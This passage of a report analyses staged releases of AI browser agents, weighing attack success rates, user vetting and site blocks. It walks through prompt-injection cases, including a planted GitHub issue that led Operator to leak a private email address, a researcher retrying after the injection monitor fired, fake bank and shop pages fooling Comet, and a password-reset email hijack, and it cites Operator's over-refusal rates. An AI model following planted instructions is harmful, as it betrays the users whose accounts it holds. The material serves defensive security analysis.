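Between the first row and the last, the attack success rate falls 140-fold, but the number of hijacks rises about 70-fold because there are 10,000 times as many users. To keep the total at 11 hijacks with ten million users, the developer would need an attack success rate of about 0.001%, or one in 89,000 attacks.

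Starting with a small group therefore does limit the damage. At the pilot's rate of 11.2%, a release to ten million people would have led to about 112,000 hijacks a year instead of 11. But each person in the pilot faces a higher risk than anyone who uses the product later, which is one reason to choose pilot users carefully.

Whether 800 hijacks a year would be acceptable depends partly on whether the risk to each user or the total number of hijacks matters more. A person deciding whether to install the agent cares about their own risk, which has fallen a great deal, as the last column of the table shows. A bank that has to refund its customers cares about the total, and so does an attacker, whose income depends on the number of victims. If ten million users attract more attackers and each agent meets one hostile page a year instead of one every ten years, the total rises from 800 to 8,000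 with no change in the attack success rate.

The number of users is also only a rough guide to exposure. OpenAI let Pro subscribers send ChatGPT agent 400 requests a month and Plus subscribers 40, so 1,000 Pro subscribers could encounter as many hostile pages as 10,000 Plus subscribers.

The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn about attacks from a pilot. Anthropic had 1,000 users for three weeks before it expanded to 10,000. At 0.1 hostile pages per user per year, their agents would have met about six hostile pages in that time, and the expected number of hijacks would have been 0.6. The chance of seeing no hijacks would have been roughly even, so Anthropic could have learned very little from an uneventful three weeks about whether the extension was safe for ten times as many people.

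Even 0.1 may be too high for a pilot. An attacker who wants many victims has little reason to write attacks for 1,000 people scattered across the web. Pilot users could still come across text planted for other companies' agents, and Anthropic noted at the time that such agents were already appearing. Users might not notice a successful attack, though, because planted instructions can be invisible on the page. The developer would therefore have to detect many hijacks through its own monitoring. If a pilot turns up few or no hijacks, the agent may be safe, or attackers may not have taken an interest yet.

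### What the pilots taught

Anthropic's November 2025 comparison of the old and new versions showed that its safeguards improved during the pilot. It is harder to establish how much of the improvement came from the pilot.

When Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers, it said an accompanying safety post would include "learnings from the pilot". In that post, Anthropic reported results against its own automated attacker. It credited the progress to training on instructions planted in simulated web pages, to better classifiers and to human red-teamers, who it said consistently find more creative attacks than automated systems do. Anthropic could have done most of this work without outside users. It did not report how many attacks pilot users encountered, how many worked or what they looked like.

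When Anthropic later announced general availability, it listed "real-world monitoring" as a source of the attacks it trains Claude to resist, along with automated attackers and outside red-teamers. This is the best sign that real use has fed into the defences, but Anthropic did not say how many of the attacks came from monitoring.

The lessons about usefulness are easier to see. By December 2025 Anthropic had added what it called its most requested feature, a link between the extension and its coding tool. In a post quoted in Privacy Guides' *OpenAI's AI Atlas Browser Discontinued After Less Than a Year* (2026), James Sun of OpenAI wrote that the features replacing Atlas "were built on what we learned from Atlas users". OpenAI lists multiple tabs, downloads, better navigation and support for logging in to accounts among the improvements. At launch, Atlas's agent could not download files,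 a limit OpenAI had presented as a safeguard. Developers therefore learn from early users, among other things, which restrictions those users find inconvenient.

A cautious pilot also produces the least evidence about the riskiest uses. Anthropic blocked financial sites, advised pilot users to avoid legal and medical ones, and looked for testers without sensitive setups. These precautions were reasonable for an agent that failed 11.2% of its attack tests, but they meant the pilot could show little about how the extension would behave on a bank's website.

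A closed pilot also keeps out independent researchers, unless the developer invites them. Meta learned of the flaw in Muse's virtual machines through its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security problems. Developers can get some of the same benefit before a wide release by hiring red-teamers, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did. But hired testers work within limits the developer sets, and the public learns only what the developer decides to publish.

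### When to let more people in

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all stated conditions for release, but none announced a number that the agent had to reach. Anthropic wanted attack success rates "much closer to zero", which could mean 1% or 0.001%. OpenAI said it would expand Operator once it was confident, a condition that outsiders cannot check.

Without a number, the best available test is whether each expansion came with new evidence. Anthropic may have had internal evidence for all four of its expansions, but it published figures for only two. When it went from 1,000 to 10,000 users, its release notes listed longer workflows, saved shortcuts and suggested prompts, but no safety results. When it expanded to all Max subscribers, it published detailed attack figures and said the improvements had informed its decision. When it added the other paid plans in December, it cited "months of real-world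 testing" and again pointed to a new feature. It published another full set of test results with general availability.

The product also changed between stages. In September 2025 Claude became able to keep working while the user looked at another tab, and by November it could run scheduled tasks. Earlier users had approved actions one by one, but with general availability Claude began, by default, to approve the ones it judged safe. Evidence from people who supervised each step applies less to an agent that works alone, so some of what Anthropic learned at each stage was out of date by the next.

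Published attack figures can also make a release stage look safer than it is. In November 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the newest safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic tested the same model, with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, against a harder set of attacks from professional red-teamers, and 16.7% succeeded. The tests differed in other ways, including the model's reasoning settings, but the stronger attacks probably explain most of the gap. If attackers that skilled had targeted the extension in November, the new users would have been much less safe than the 1.4% figure suggested.

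This is a fair argument against fixing a numerical threshold in advance. A developer that had promised to expand access at 2% on the November test would have met its target while still being vulnerable to better attacks. Newer Claude models later scored 0% on the older test without any added safeguards, and Anthropic retired it. A threshold tied to one test becomes easier to pass as developers train against similar attacks.

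A developer could instead commit to a limit on expected harm. It would decide how many hijacks it would accept, measure the attack success rate with the strongest attacks it could find, and calculate how many users it could admit. With a limit of 11 hijacks a year and the illustrative exposure of 0.1, an attack success rate of 0.08% would allow about 140,000 users. The developer would have to repeat the calculation whenever the attacks improved and set separate limits for severe and minor harm.

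A pilot is well suited to measuring the missing figure, exposure, which is the number of hostile pages an agent meets per user per year. If every place in Anthropic's pilot was filled, its users had accumulated about 1,950 years of use by late November 2025. At 0.1 hostile pages per user per year, their agents would have met about 195 such pages. If Anthropic's monitoring had caught them all, Anthropic could have estimated the pilot's exposure to within about 15%. Exposure might rise as the product became popular and attracted attackers, so the developer would have to keep measuring it at every later stage.

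## Choosing who counts as a trusted user

Anthropic said its August 2025 pilot was for "trusted users", but it invited any Max subscriber to join the waitlist and did not describe any check on them. Developers have trusted people with risky AI products on at least four grounds: the person understands the risk and has little to lose, pays for an expensive plan, has passed a check of identity and purpose, or works for an organisation whose administrator limits what the agent can do. A person can easily qualify on one of these grounds and fail on another.

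### Testers with little to lose

Anthropic asked for testers who were comfortable with Claude acting for them in Chrome and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Their comfort was a form of consent, since Anthropic had published its attack success rates and told applicants that vulnerabilities remained. Excluding sensitive setups limits the damage if an attack works. Neither condition shows that a tester is honest, but Anthropic was worried more about hostile pages and emails than about dishonest testers.

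Applicants had to judge both conditions for themselves, and they may not realise that their setup is sensitive. Many websites let users reset passwords by email, so access to an ordinary personal mailbox can give access to much more valuable accounts.

Creating a low-risk setup may be more reliable than looking for people who already have one. Anthropic now recommends a separate browser profile without access to banking, healthcare or government accounts. Almost anyone who kept to such a profile could be a low-stakes tester.

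### Subscribers to an expensive plan

Anthropic's pilot was open only to Max subscribers, who paid about $100 to $200 a month, according to ITdaily's *Claude in Chrome*. OpenAI gave Operator to Pro subscribers first. A high price keeps the group small and discourages casual abuse. The price may also reflect what the agent costs to run. When Operator launched, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman promised to make it better, cheaper and more widely available.

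Payment is not evidence of how a subscriber intends to use a plan. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Operator*, a security researcher describes paying $200 for a month's access and using it to develop attacks. He planted instructions in an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and strangers can post bug reports. When he asked Operator to look into the issue, it opened the account settings of another site where he was signed in and copied a private email address. It then typed the address into a page he controlled, which captured text as it was typed. Operator often asked for confirmation before submitting a form, but hardly ever before typing.

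When the researcher's tests set off OpenAI's injection monitor, he waited a few days and tried again with improved text, often successfully. A criminal could have paid for the same month of practice. The researcher reported the attack to OpenAI about three weeks before publishing it, and it no longer seemed to work by the time he published.

### People whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked

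Cybersecurity offers the clearest example of identity-checked access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from the code's owner or from someone planning a break-in. An AI developer that cannot tell them apart has to help both or refuse both.

Refusing both leads to unnecessary refusals, as OpenAI found with Operator, which it had tuned to be especially cautious. On a standard test, Operator avoided them only 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. If OpenAI knows more about who is asking, it can refuse less often.

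OpenAI now calls the programme Daybreak. According to OpenAI, an individual must have a paid plan and a hardware security key (a small device used to sign in), and must pass an identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the check includes government ID and the "know your customer" screening that banks use.

Approval can greatly change what a person can do. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers of access, Blue for most defenders and Red for advanced work such as developing exploits. On a set of advanced cybersecurity requests, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while a specialised model available through Red completed 95.0%.

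OpenAI was stricter still with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model, with the right tools and access, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Only a small group of testers would have its advanced cyber capabilities at first. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. OpenAI planned to extend this access through Blue, but in November 2026 Blue members still had Astra's standard safeguards and only Red members got fewer refusals.

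Checking identity makes sense when the danger is a user who wants to attack someone. OpenAI can ban a person it has identified, and the hardware key makes it harder for a criminal to take over an approved account. But an applicant with a real passport and job can still lie about their plans. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

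### Employees whose administrator sets the limits

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* explains how a company can decide what an agent may do for its staff. Administrators can turn the Claude extension on or off, and some Enterprise customers can grant it only to certain roles. They can also write an allowlist of sites Claude may use or a blocklist of sites it may not. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* says the blocklist applies whatever permissions the employee has given.

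Anthropic recommends that a company run its own small pilot. The administrator would start with a short allowlist of trusted sites, restrict who can install the extension, and expand access as feedback comes in.

The extension is on by default for Team plans, and for Enterprise plans unless the company has already disabled it. An administrator who has never opened the settings has therefore let employees use it without deciding who should have access. This fits poorly with Anthropic's safety page, which strongly advises against using the extension in work accounts with sensitive company data.

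Anthropic reverses the default for organisations that have enabled its settings for HIPAA, the US law that protects health information. Claude in Chrome stays off until an Owner, the top-level administrator, turns it on. Even then, it cannot open any site until an Owner allows specific sites or changes the default policy. Despite these controls, Anthropic recommends against using the extension on pages with regulated data, and does not cover it under the contract HIPAA requires for vendors that handle patient records.

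Anthropic could start every company with no permitted sites. Many administrators would find this annoying, and some would never get around to allowing any. But the companies that did use the extension would have chosen which sites it could access, and administrators are better placed than Anthropic to know which of their sites hold sensitive data.

### Why vetting does little against a hostile page

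Vetting users protects against users who want to cause harm, but it does not protect against prompt injection, where the attacker is a third party who never applied for access and the honest user is the victim. A verified user's agent is exposed to the same planted text as any other agent.

OpenAI similarly treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate dangers for Astra, and it addresses the model's actions with training and monitoring. It also advises approved Daybreak members to run security work in isolated environments, away from the open internet and sensitive production systems. This advice implies that passing the identity check does not make a member's agents safe.

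Vetting could even make a hijack worse. An approved user's agent may refuse fewer dangerous requests, so an attacker who could never pass OpenAI's checks might gain by planting instructions where that agent will read them. The agent would again be a confused deputy, giving the attacker the benefit of the user's approved status as well as access to the user's accounts.

Choosing users can still reduce the harm from hostile pages, but only by selecting people who are alert, have agreed to the risk and are less exposed. One user's expected yearly loss from hijacks is

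hostile pages the agent meets × attack success rate × share of hijacks the user fails to stop × loss per hijack.

Checking that a user is honest changes none of these four terms. A careful user may visit fewer risky pages and stop more hijacks, and a user without valuable accounts loses less when a hijack succeeds.

Two hypothetical users have agents that each encounter an average of one hostile page every ten years. A careful tester stops half of all hijacks and loses $200 whenever one gets through. An inattentive subscriber with valuable accounts stops one in ten and loses $20,000 whenever one gets through. The table shows their expected yearly losses at the two attack success rates Anthropic published for its extension.

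| User | At 11.2% | At 0.08% |
|---|---|---|
| Careful tester | $1.12 | Less than $0.01 |
| Inattentive subscriber | $202 | $1.44 |

With these numbers, choosing the tester instead of the subscriber cuts the expected loss 180-fold, slightly more than the 140-fold difference between the two attack success rates. The dollar amounts are guesses, but people's accounts do differ this much in value. The benefit lasts only while the developer chooses who gets access, because at general availability the inattentive subscriber can join too.

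### The wealthy subscriber

Starting with the most expensive plan probably brings in more people like the subscriber in the table, because someone who pays $200 a month for an AI service is more likely than average to run a business or manage other people's money. Anthropic's decision to recruit testers from Max therefore worked against its request for testers without sensitive setups.

Wealthy testers have some advantages. They may be experienced users who know that agents make mistakes, and losing $20,000 may hurt them less than losing $200 hurts someone poorer. But an attacker who can choose a target will prefer the one with more to steal, and a subscriber's wealth does not protect their clients or employees.

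OpenAI has taken the opposite approach with some users at higher risk of attack. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* presents an optional setting for such users, including executives and security teams. According to *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode*, a post by the AI consultancy Gend, the setting disables agent mode. OpenAI might therefore give executives on the Pro plan a browser agent before most other users, even though they are also among the first it would encourage to turn it off.

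### The vetted employee and the hostile email

Suppose a company has checked an employee's references and trained her to spot phishing. Her administrator has allowlisted webmail because she needs it for work. An attacker emails her, and she asks the agent to summarise her inbox. The agent may read the email and act on it before she sees it, so her training helps only if the agent pauses or she is watching closely.

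The administrator's limits work whether or not she is alert. In the GitHub attack on Operator, the agent had to visit the attacker's page to hand over the stolen address. An allowlist that included GitHub but not that page would have blocked the visit. It would not have stopped the resignation letter attack, which required access only to the mailbox.

The administrator also accepts the risk on the employee's behalf. A company can install the extension on employees' browsers through its usual management tools, so an employee may get a browser agent she didn't ask for. Volunteers in Anthropic's pilot, by contrast, had read about the risks and applied.

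### People who never agreed

A tester can accept a risk to their own accounts, but not on behalf of the people who write to them. A misdirected email, like the one in OpenAI's test of Operator, could expose private information about someone who has never used the product. Even when nothing goes wrong, Claude's screenshots become part of the conversation, and Anthropic warns that they can capture information "belonging to you or others".

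Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does for them in the browser, including the messages it sends and the data it accesses. This may help decide who should answer for any harm, but the person harmed still had no say. Website owners are in a similar position. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents and their safety features, points out that these owners may have no relationship with an agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms.

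Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension on sites that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, this rules out almost every mailbox, including the ones where Anthropic's own staff had Claude draft replies. Users therefore have to give up much of what makes the agent useful to avoid putting other people's information at risk.

A reasonable rule is that a tester's consent should not justify weaker safeguards on actions that mainly affect others. Requiring consent from everyone affected would be too strict, since people do not ask their correspondents for permission before hiring an assistant or installing a new email program. A tester can accept the risk of letting Claude reorganise a private to-do list without asking, because the risk falls only on the tester. Sending a message also affects the recipient, so the developer has good reason to keep the confirmation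 even if the tester finds it tedious. OpenAI's policy for Operator rated actions by possible harm "to the user or others" and called for safeguards such as confirmation before sending email.

### Fairness, and whether volunteers resemble later users

Early access to a browser agent is both a privilege and a burden. Anthropic's first testers paid at least $100 a month for a plan that let them try the agent when it was most vulnerable, and what Anthropic learned could benefit later users. Developers could make this fairer by paying testers or promising to cover their losses, which would also let them recruit people who cannot afford the top plan.

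Daybreak is closed to under-18s and unavailable in some regions. OpenAI's support staff cannot override a failed identity check or explain why it failed. OpenAI also removed some Blue members' access because of a technical error in its verification process, then asked them to reapply with no guarantee of approval.

A refusal can be serious in an emergency. Forlini reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, tried to use Anthropic's models to counter the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents. The models refused, so Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model. Waiting a few months for a browser agent is usually much less serious, because most people can still do the task by hand.

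Early users also differ from later ones even when nobody selects them. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites research showing that people use Comet's agent mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations, and that agent use is higher in richer countries. A pilot limited to people who have expensive plans and are comfortable with the agent probably exaggerates these differences.

This can make a pilot look safer than the later product. Suppose careful testers stop 80% of hijacks and later users stop only 20%. Out of every 100 hijacks, 20 would do damage in the pilot and 80 after general release, even with the same agent. Careful testers reduce harm during the pilot, but they also make it harder to see how much the agent relies on them to stop hijacks.

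A developer can partly correct for this by recording what the agent tried to do before the user stepped in, instead of counting only the attacks that did damage. The developer still has to find out how often ordinary users step in. To do that, it could recruit a more varied group, including less careful testers, and limit their risk by giving each person a separate browser profile with no valuable accounts.

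## Keeping agents off financial and other sensitive sites

Even a carefully chosen user may ask an agent to do something risky, such as pay an electricity bill from the user's bank account. The agent would have to open the bank's website, where the user may already be logged in, and send the money to the right payee.

A site block on the bank would stop the agent from carrying out this request, or even from checking the balance. An ask-first rule would let it in once the user agreed, and it could then do anything that no other rule forbids. A task ban on payments would let it open the bank's site and read the balance, but it would have to refuse to send the money, whether there, on the electricity company's website or through a payment app.

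Site blocks and ask-first rules depend on which site the agent is on, which ordinary code can check by comparing the address with a list. Enforcing a task ban requires judgement about what the agent is doing, such as whether a click amounts to a payment. This difference largely determines how well each rule works when a hostile page has fooled the model.

### What the developers chose

When Anthropic launched its Chrome extension in August 2025, it blocked Claude from sites offering financial services, adult content and pirated content. *CLAUDE-in-CHROME_MONOfile_LLMs-txt_CopyPasta_DOCS.md*, saved by the GitHub user thedavidyoungblood, is a copy of Anthropic's help pages from after the extension expanded to all paid plans in December 2025. It lists banks, trading platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the blocked categories. Anthropic also banned Claude from trading shares on any site,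 but let it make purchases on sites that weren't blocked if the user gave permission.

By 31 October 2026, Anthropic had replaced its block on financial sites with a rule that the agent must ask first. It still blocked adult and pirated content and banned share trading.

Anthropic tightened its task bans over the same period. Its permissions guide now prohibits purchases, financial transactions and creating accounts in every permission mode. The older pages allowed all three with the user's approval. Under the new rules, Claude could open the bank's website with permission but could not pay the electricity bill. However, Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says Claude asks before making a purchase, which implies it can make one. A customer who reads both documents cannot tell whether Claude would refuse to pay or ask first.

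OpenAI relied more on task bans when it released Operator in January 2025. It had the agent refuse banking transactions and other high-stakes decisions, and barred it completely from buying or selling shares. OpenAI also blocked websites that could enable illegal activity, but did not describe blocking bank websites. So Operator could buy groceries after a confirmation, but was supposed to refuse to pay the bill from the bank account.

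OpenAI has since replaced Operator, and it is unclear which of these refusals its current agents still make. This matters more now that OpenAI's cloud browser can work on sites that require a login.

Parker explains that Google's Chrome agent needs the user's confirmation before it opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking transactions or personal medical information, and before it signs in with a password saved in Google Password Manager. If a user asked Chrome to pay a bill, it might therefore ask before opening the bank's site and again before signing in. It would then try to pause before the payment or leave the last step to the user.

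Perplexity lets companies set their own rules for its Comet browser. According to Morales's *Comet Policies and Controls*, Comet supports more than 500 of the policies that administrators use to manage Chromium browsers, including rules that block or allow particular websites. It is unclear whether Comet has a default rule on banks for home users.

| Agent and date | Opening a bank's website | Paying | Share trading | Email |
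|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | No block described | Refuses banking transactions, asks before purchases | Banned | Allowed in watch mode |
| Claude extension, after December 2025 | Blocked | Asks before purchases | Banned | Allowed |
| Chrome, December 2025 | Asks first | Tries to pause before purchases | No rule described | Tries to pause before sending |
| Claude extension, November 2026 | Asks first | Banned in one document, asks first in another | Banned | Allowed |

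### When and why Anthropic opened banks to Claude

Anthropic does not seem to have announced the change. The extension's release notes up to December 2025 do not mention financial sites. The safety page with the new rule cites test results for Claude Opus 4.8, which launched on 28 May 2026 according to Anthropic's *Release notes*. So Anthropic probably lifted the block between the end of May and the end of October, although it could have changed the rule before it updated the test results.

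Another page still contradicts the new rule. According to Anthropic's safety page on 1 December 2026, Claude asked before opening financial sites. A day later, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome troubleshooting* still listed banks, investment platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges among the categories blocked by default. The wording of that list matches the older help pages, so Anthropic probably forgot to update it. A user who relies on the list might stay logged in to their bank, believing that Claude cannot open its site.

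Anthropic has not explained why it lifted the block. The most likely reason is better defences against prompt injection. Anthropic described these when it announced the extension's general availability, within the same few months, but the announcement did not mention banks. Commercial demand may also have contributed, since Anthropic promoted the extension for using internal dashboards and vendor portals that don't connect directly to Claude. Anthropic's *Release notes* list a feature called Personal Finance in Claude for 5 November 2026, but there is no evidence linking it to the change.

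Anthropic still advises against managing financial accounts with the extension, but users decide whether to follow that advice when the permission request appears. Those who have not read the safety page may not know about the advice.

### How a list works

A developer first needs a list of addresses sorted into categories. Google's security post and Anthropic's safety page don't explain how the companies compile theirs. When the agent proposes to open a page, code takes the host from the address and looks it up in the list. An entry for examplebank.com should also cover login.examplebank.com, but not examplebank.com.attacker.net, which belongs to whoever owns attacker.net.

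The code has to repeat this check whenever the page changes, because a link on a harmless site can lead to a bank. An extension can do this if the browser notifies it of each new page. Anthropic's help pages said the Claude extension requests one of its permissions at installation for this purpose, so that Claude can step in on a high-risk website.

Developers can enforce the rule at different points. *Navigation blocked* describes how Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, can stop a forbidden page from loading. The agent's session stays open, so it can carry on with other sites. According to Anthropic, the browser in its desktop app still loads a blocked page if an employee types in an address that their company has blocked. The page appears under a warning banner and the employee can use it, but Claude's tools do not work there.

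Browserbase uses an allowlist, so the agent can open only approved sites. This is much safer against unknown sites than a blocklist, which allows any site that isn't listed. But an allowlist suits a company that uses twenty approved tools better than a person who shops all over the web.

### Why code resists injection better than instructions

Developers also often write rules into the model's instructions. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* quotes instructions that another researcher extracted from Operator. They told the model to refuse tasks involving alcohol, cigarettes, weapons or gambling, and to leave CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out automated visitors) to the user. Willison was amused that OpenAI tried to prevent Operator from solving CAPTCHAs by telling it not to. An unofficial summary on Mintlify of the Claude extension's instructions includes similar bans on giving out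 bank details and executing trades.

An attacker can try to persuade a model to ignore an instruction, for example by claiming on a hostile page that the user has already authorised the payment or that the bank is only a test site. A check against a list of sites does not depend on the page's content, so it still applies to examplebank.com whatever the attacker has persuaded the model to propose.

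Instructions and training also fail when there is no attacker. On OpenAI's synthetic test set, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it was supposed to refuse. Anthropic warned in older help pages that in the extension's most autonomous mode Claude "should ask" before purchases, but that the company could not guarantee it would, "due to the nature of LLMs". Parker writes that Chrome's agent "will require" confirmation before it opens a listed site, which depends on a fixed check, but "will try to pause" before a purchase.

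However, a list of sites cannot enforce a ban on a task. A "Continue" button can send money on one website and open another form on the next, and the URL may not change after the click. The system therefore has to interpret each action. Google gives part of this job to a second model, which receives a description of each proposed action but none of the page's raw content, so an attacker cannot give it instructions directly. This model checks whether the action serves the user's goal, so it would probably reject a transfer during a search for recipes. It is less likely to detect a wrong payee when the user did ask for a payment.

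Some bans on Anthropic's list could hardly be enforced except through the model's judgement. One forbids "completing instructions from emails or web content", which amounts to forbidding Claude to fall for prompt injection. If Claude could follow that rule every time, most of the other protections would be unnecessary.

Ask-first rules work best against attacks unrelated to the user's task. Code can guarantee that the agent asks first, but not that the user answers correctly. A user who wanted a recipe has an obvious reason to refuse when the agent asks to open their bank's site. But if they told the agent to pay a bill, they expect the request and will approve it, even if text planted in the emailed bill has changed the account number.

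The user may also be asked only once, because on websites where Claude needs approval for every action, Anthropic's permission request includes the option "Always allow actions on this site". Anthropic recommends this only for sites the user completely trusts, and most people trust their bank. But the danger usually comes from text the agent has read elsewhere, and even a trustworthy bank will carry out a fraudulent instruction sent from the user's own session.

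### Missing banks and fake ones

Anthropic admits that it has probably missed some sites in its restricted categories and asks users to report them. The United States alone has thousands of banks and credit unions. If a list covers the banks of 98% of users, the other 2% are unprotected every time they visit their bank's site. Although people notice when an agent wrongly refuses to open a site, they don't notice when it fails to ask a question they weren't expecting, so these users are unlikely to report the omission.

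Fake bank sites are harder to block, because their addresses will not be on any list of banks. In 2025 Nati Tal and Shaked Chen of the security company Guardio showed how one could work against Comet, as Techopedia reported. They posed as an investment manager at the bank Wells Fargo and sent an email from a new ProtonMail account. The email linked to a real, active phishing page that Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns about dangerous sites, had not flagged. Comet treated the email as a task from the bank, opened the link without checking it, and prompted the user to enter their login details.

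In another test, the researchers built a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. Comet put the watch in the cart and filled in the user's saved address and credit card to complete the purchase without asking. When they repeated the test, Comet sometimes refused and sometimes asked the user to finish the checkout. The researchers said leaving such a decision to the agent was like a coin toss.

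Both attacks worked without planted instructions. The pages deceived the agent as they might have deceived a person, though a person might have noticed the wrong address. In the Wells Fargo test, Comet may even have made the fraud more convincing, because the user saw the login page only after their own software had accepted it.

A block on banks would not have stopped either attack, and an ask-first rule would not have triggered. A fake bank cannot use the victim's logged-in session, because the browser sends the real bank's cookies only to the real bank. The fake site has to collect a password or card number, so rules about entering data are more useful. Anthropic's ban on handling card data covers what happened in the fake shop, but it works only if Claude obeys it. A password manager can also help, since it normally offers a saved password only at the address where the user saved it.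 It gives less protection for a saved card, which is meant to work in any shop.

Guardio wanted AI browsers to check a site's reputation before opening it, warn about imitation addresses and look for signs of phishing as the agent works. Chrome's agent has some of these protections, including Safe Browsing and software on the user's device that looks for scams, but Guardio's phishing page had got past Safe Browsing. Google's pause before purchases would give the user a chance to notice a fake shop.

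Perplexity may have fixed these weaknesses since 2025, so Comet might perform differently on Guardio's tests today. Zenity's researchers hijacked Comet again in August 2026, but they used planted instructions, so their result is weak evidence of how Comet would handle fake shops.

### Why email usually stays open

Developers seldom block email, although access to a mailbox can give access to most of a person's other accounts. Gmail was among the first sites that Anthropic taught the Claude extension to navigate, in September 2025. OpenAI let Operator use email but required the user to watch. Both companies had good commercial reasons to allow email, since sorting messages and drafting replies are among the most obvious uses for an agent.

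A block on banks and shops can fail completely if the agent still has access to email. An attacker opens a shop's website in their own browser and asks to reset the victim's password. The shop emails the victim a link. If the attacker has already planted instructions in the inbox, the agent may forward the link to the attacker, who can then set a new password. The agent has visited only the mailbox, so the block on shops is never triggered. Many banks require more than an emailed link, so their accounts are harder to take over this way, but plenty of websites with saved cards do not.

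Anthropic acknowledges part of this risk. When it announced general availability, it gave the example of a user who asks Claude to draft replies to emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's other emails to an attacker. Anthropic relies on the model, its scanner and its action check to stop this.

Mail can also leak through the agent's software without any planted text. Techlicious' *Claude for Chrome Flaw Lets Rogue Extension Read Gmail* reported in 2026 that two flaws, used together, let an unrelated extension in the same browser read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar through Claude, without the user clicking or approving anything. Anthropic closed the reports on both flaws, saying it already had an internal report on one and nothing outside its own systems could reach the other. Independent researchers disputed the second claim, and both flaws still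 worked when Techlicious published. Blocking Claude from Gmail might not have helped if the flaws also let the other extension bypass Claude's own restrictions.

Blocking email altogether would remove much of the reason to have a browser agent. A narrower rule might be a better trade-off. Developers could hide password-reset messages and login codes from the agent, since few people need help reading a code. Software would have to recognise those messages, and it would miss some. But it could filter them out before the model reads anything, so text planted by an attacker could not make the model ignore the rule.

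### Rules that are not about hijacking

Some restrictions protect the developer, or other people, more than the user. Operator's instructions put song lyrics in the same list as weapons and gambling. Willison guessed that OpenAI wanted to avoid a fight with the music industry, which is quick to sue. Limits on share trading also protect the user, because a mistaken trade can be expensive, but OpenAI's guidelines for Operator treated automated trading as a regulated activity that could break the law.

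Anthropic presents its blocks on adult and pirated content as safety measures. Such sites may well carry more scams than average, so the blocks probably prevent some attacks. But preventing attacks seems unlikely to be the only aim, because Anthropic lets Claude use banking sites, where a hijacked agent can do much more damage. A likelier explanation is that few customers will complain about losing help with pirated films, and that Anthropic does not want its product associated with piracy.

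Such rules may be reasonable, but they should not count as evidence that an agent is secure. A long list of forbidden categories can look reassuring even when the agent can still access the user's email. For each rule, it is more useful to ask what a hijacked agent could do if the rule did not exist.

### What a block costs and what it prevents

A block on financial sites stops harmless tasks along with dangerous ones. Users cannot have the agent check a balance, download a statement for a tax return or look for a forgotten subscription, even though none of these tasks moves money. A broad block may also cover insurers, payroll services and accounting software, which some people use all day. Frustrated users can switch to a less careful agent. In the summer of 2025, someone who left Claude because it would not open financial sites could have moved to Comet, which sometimes bought from a fake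 shop without asking the user.

Blocking an agent from financial sites limits the damage after the model has been fooled. A hijacked agent that cannot open the bank's website cannot use the user's logged-in session to read the balance or make a transfer. The block also prevents the model's own mistakes there, such as sending a large sum to the wrong person, which OpenAI gave as an example of a severe error.

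Blocking these sites also protects privacy, because Claude's screenshots become part of the conversation. If the agent never sees a bank's website, it cannot later type an account number it saw there into another site. In October 2026 Anthropic warned that Claude "can't filter sensitive content out of what it sees". It had removed that sentence by 21 November, but the updated page did not describe any new filter.

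To estimate roughly how much a block might save, suppose that out of 1,000 successful hijacks, 100 target a bank account and cost the victim $5,000 each, while the other 900 cost $100 each. The list includes the bank targeted in 98 of those 100 hijacks. Under the ask-first rule, users refuse half the requests to open a listed bank's site. For the last column, suppose also that attackers who cannot reach the bank turn to the victim's email and cause $1,000 of damage there.

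| Rule | Total loss if thwarted attackers give up | Total loss if they turn to email |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | $590,000 | $590,000 |
| Ask first | $345,000 | $394,000 |
| Site block | $100,000 | $198,000 |

With these invented numbers, the block prevents between two-thirds and five-sixths of the losses, and the ask-first rule prevents between a third and two-fifths. The difference between the columns is the extra loss from leaving email open.

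The same numbers help judge Anthropic's decision. If attackers turn to email, the average hijack costs $198 with the block and $394 with the ask-first rule. At the pilot's attack success rate of 11.2%, each hostile page would have cost users about $22 on average, even with the block. At 0.08%, it would cost about 32 cents with the ask-first rule and 16 cents with the block. The two rates come from different tests, so the improvement is uncertain, but it would have to be much smaller than it looks for the new arrangement to be riskier than the pilot.

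Anthropic therefore had a reasonable case for relaxing the rule, even though keeping the block would have halved the remaining loss in this example. Users will differ on whether that reduction is worth giving up help with banking. Someone with modest savings and a lot of bills to sort might accept the risk, but someone who manages a company's accounts has much more to lose. The company's administrator can restore the block by adding its banks to the organisation's blocklist.

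## Limiting accounts, sites and actions instead of blocking

An ask-first rule no longer protects a user once they have let the agent into their bank's website, so developers also limit what the agent can reach and do. They can keep the user's accounts and passwords away from it, confine it to the sites a task needs, and check each action before it takes effect.

### Working without the user's accounts

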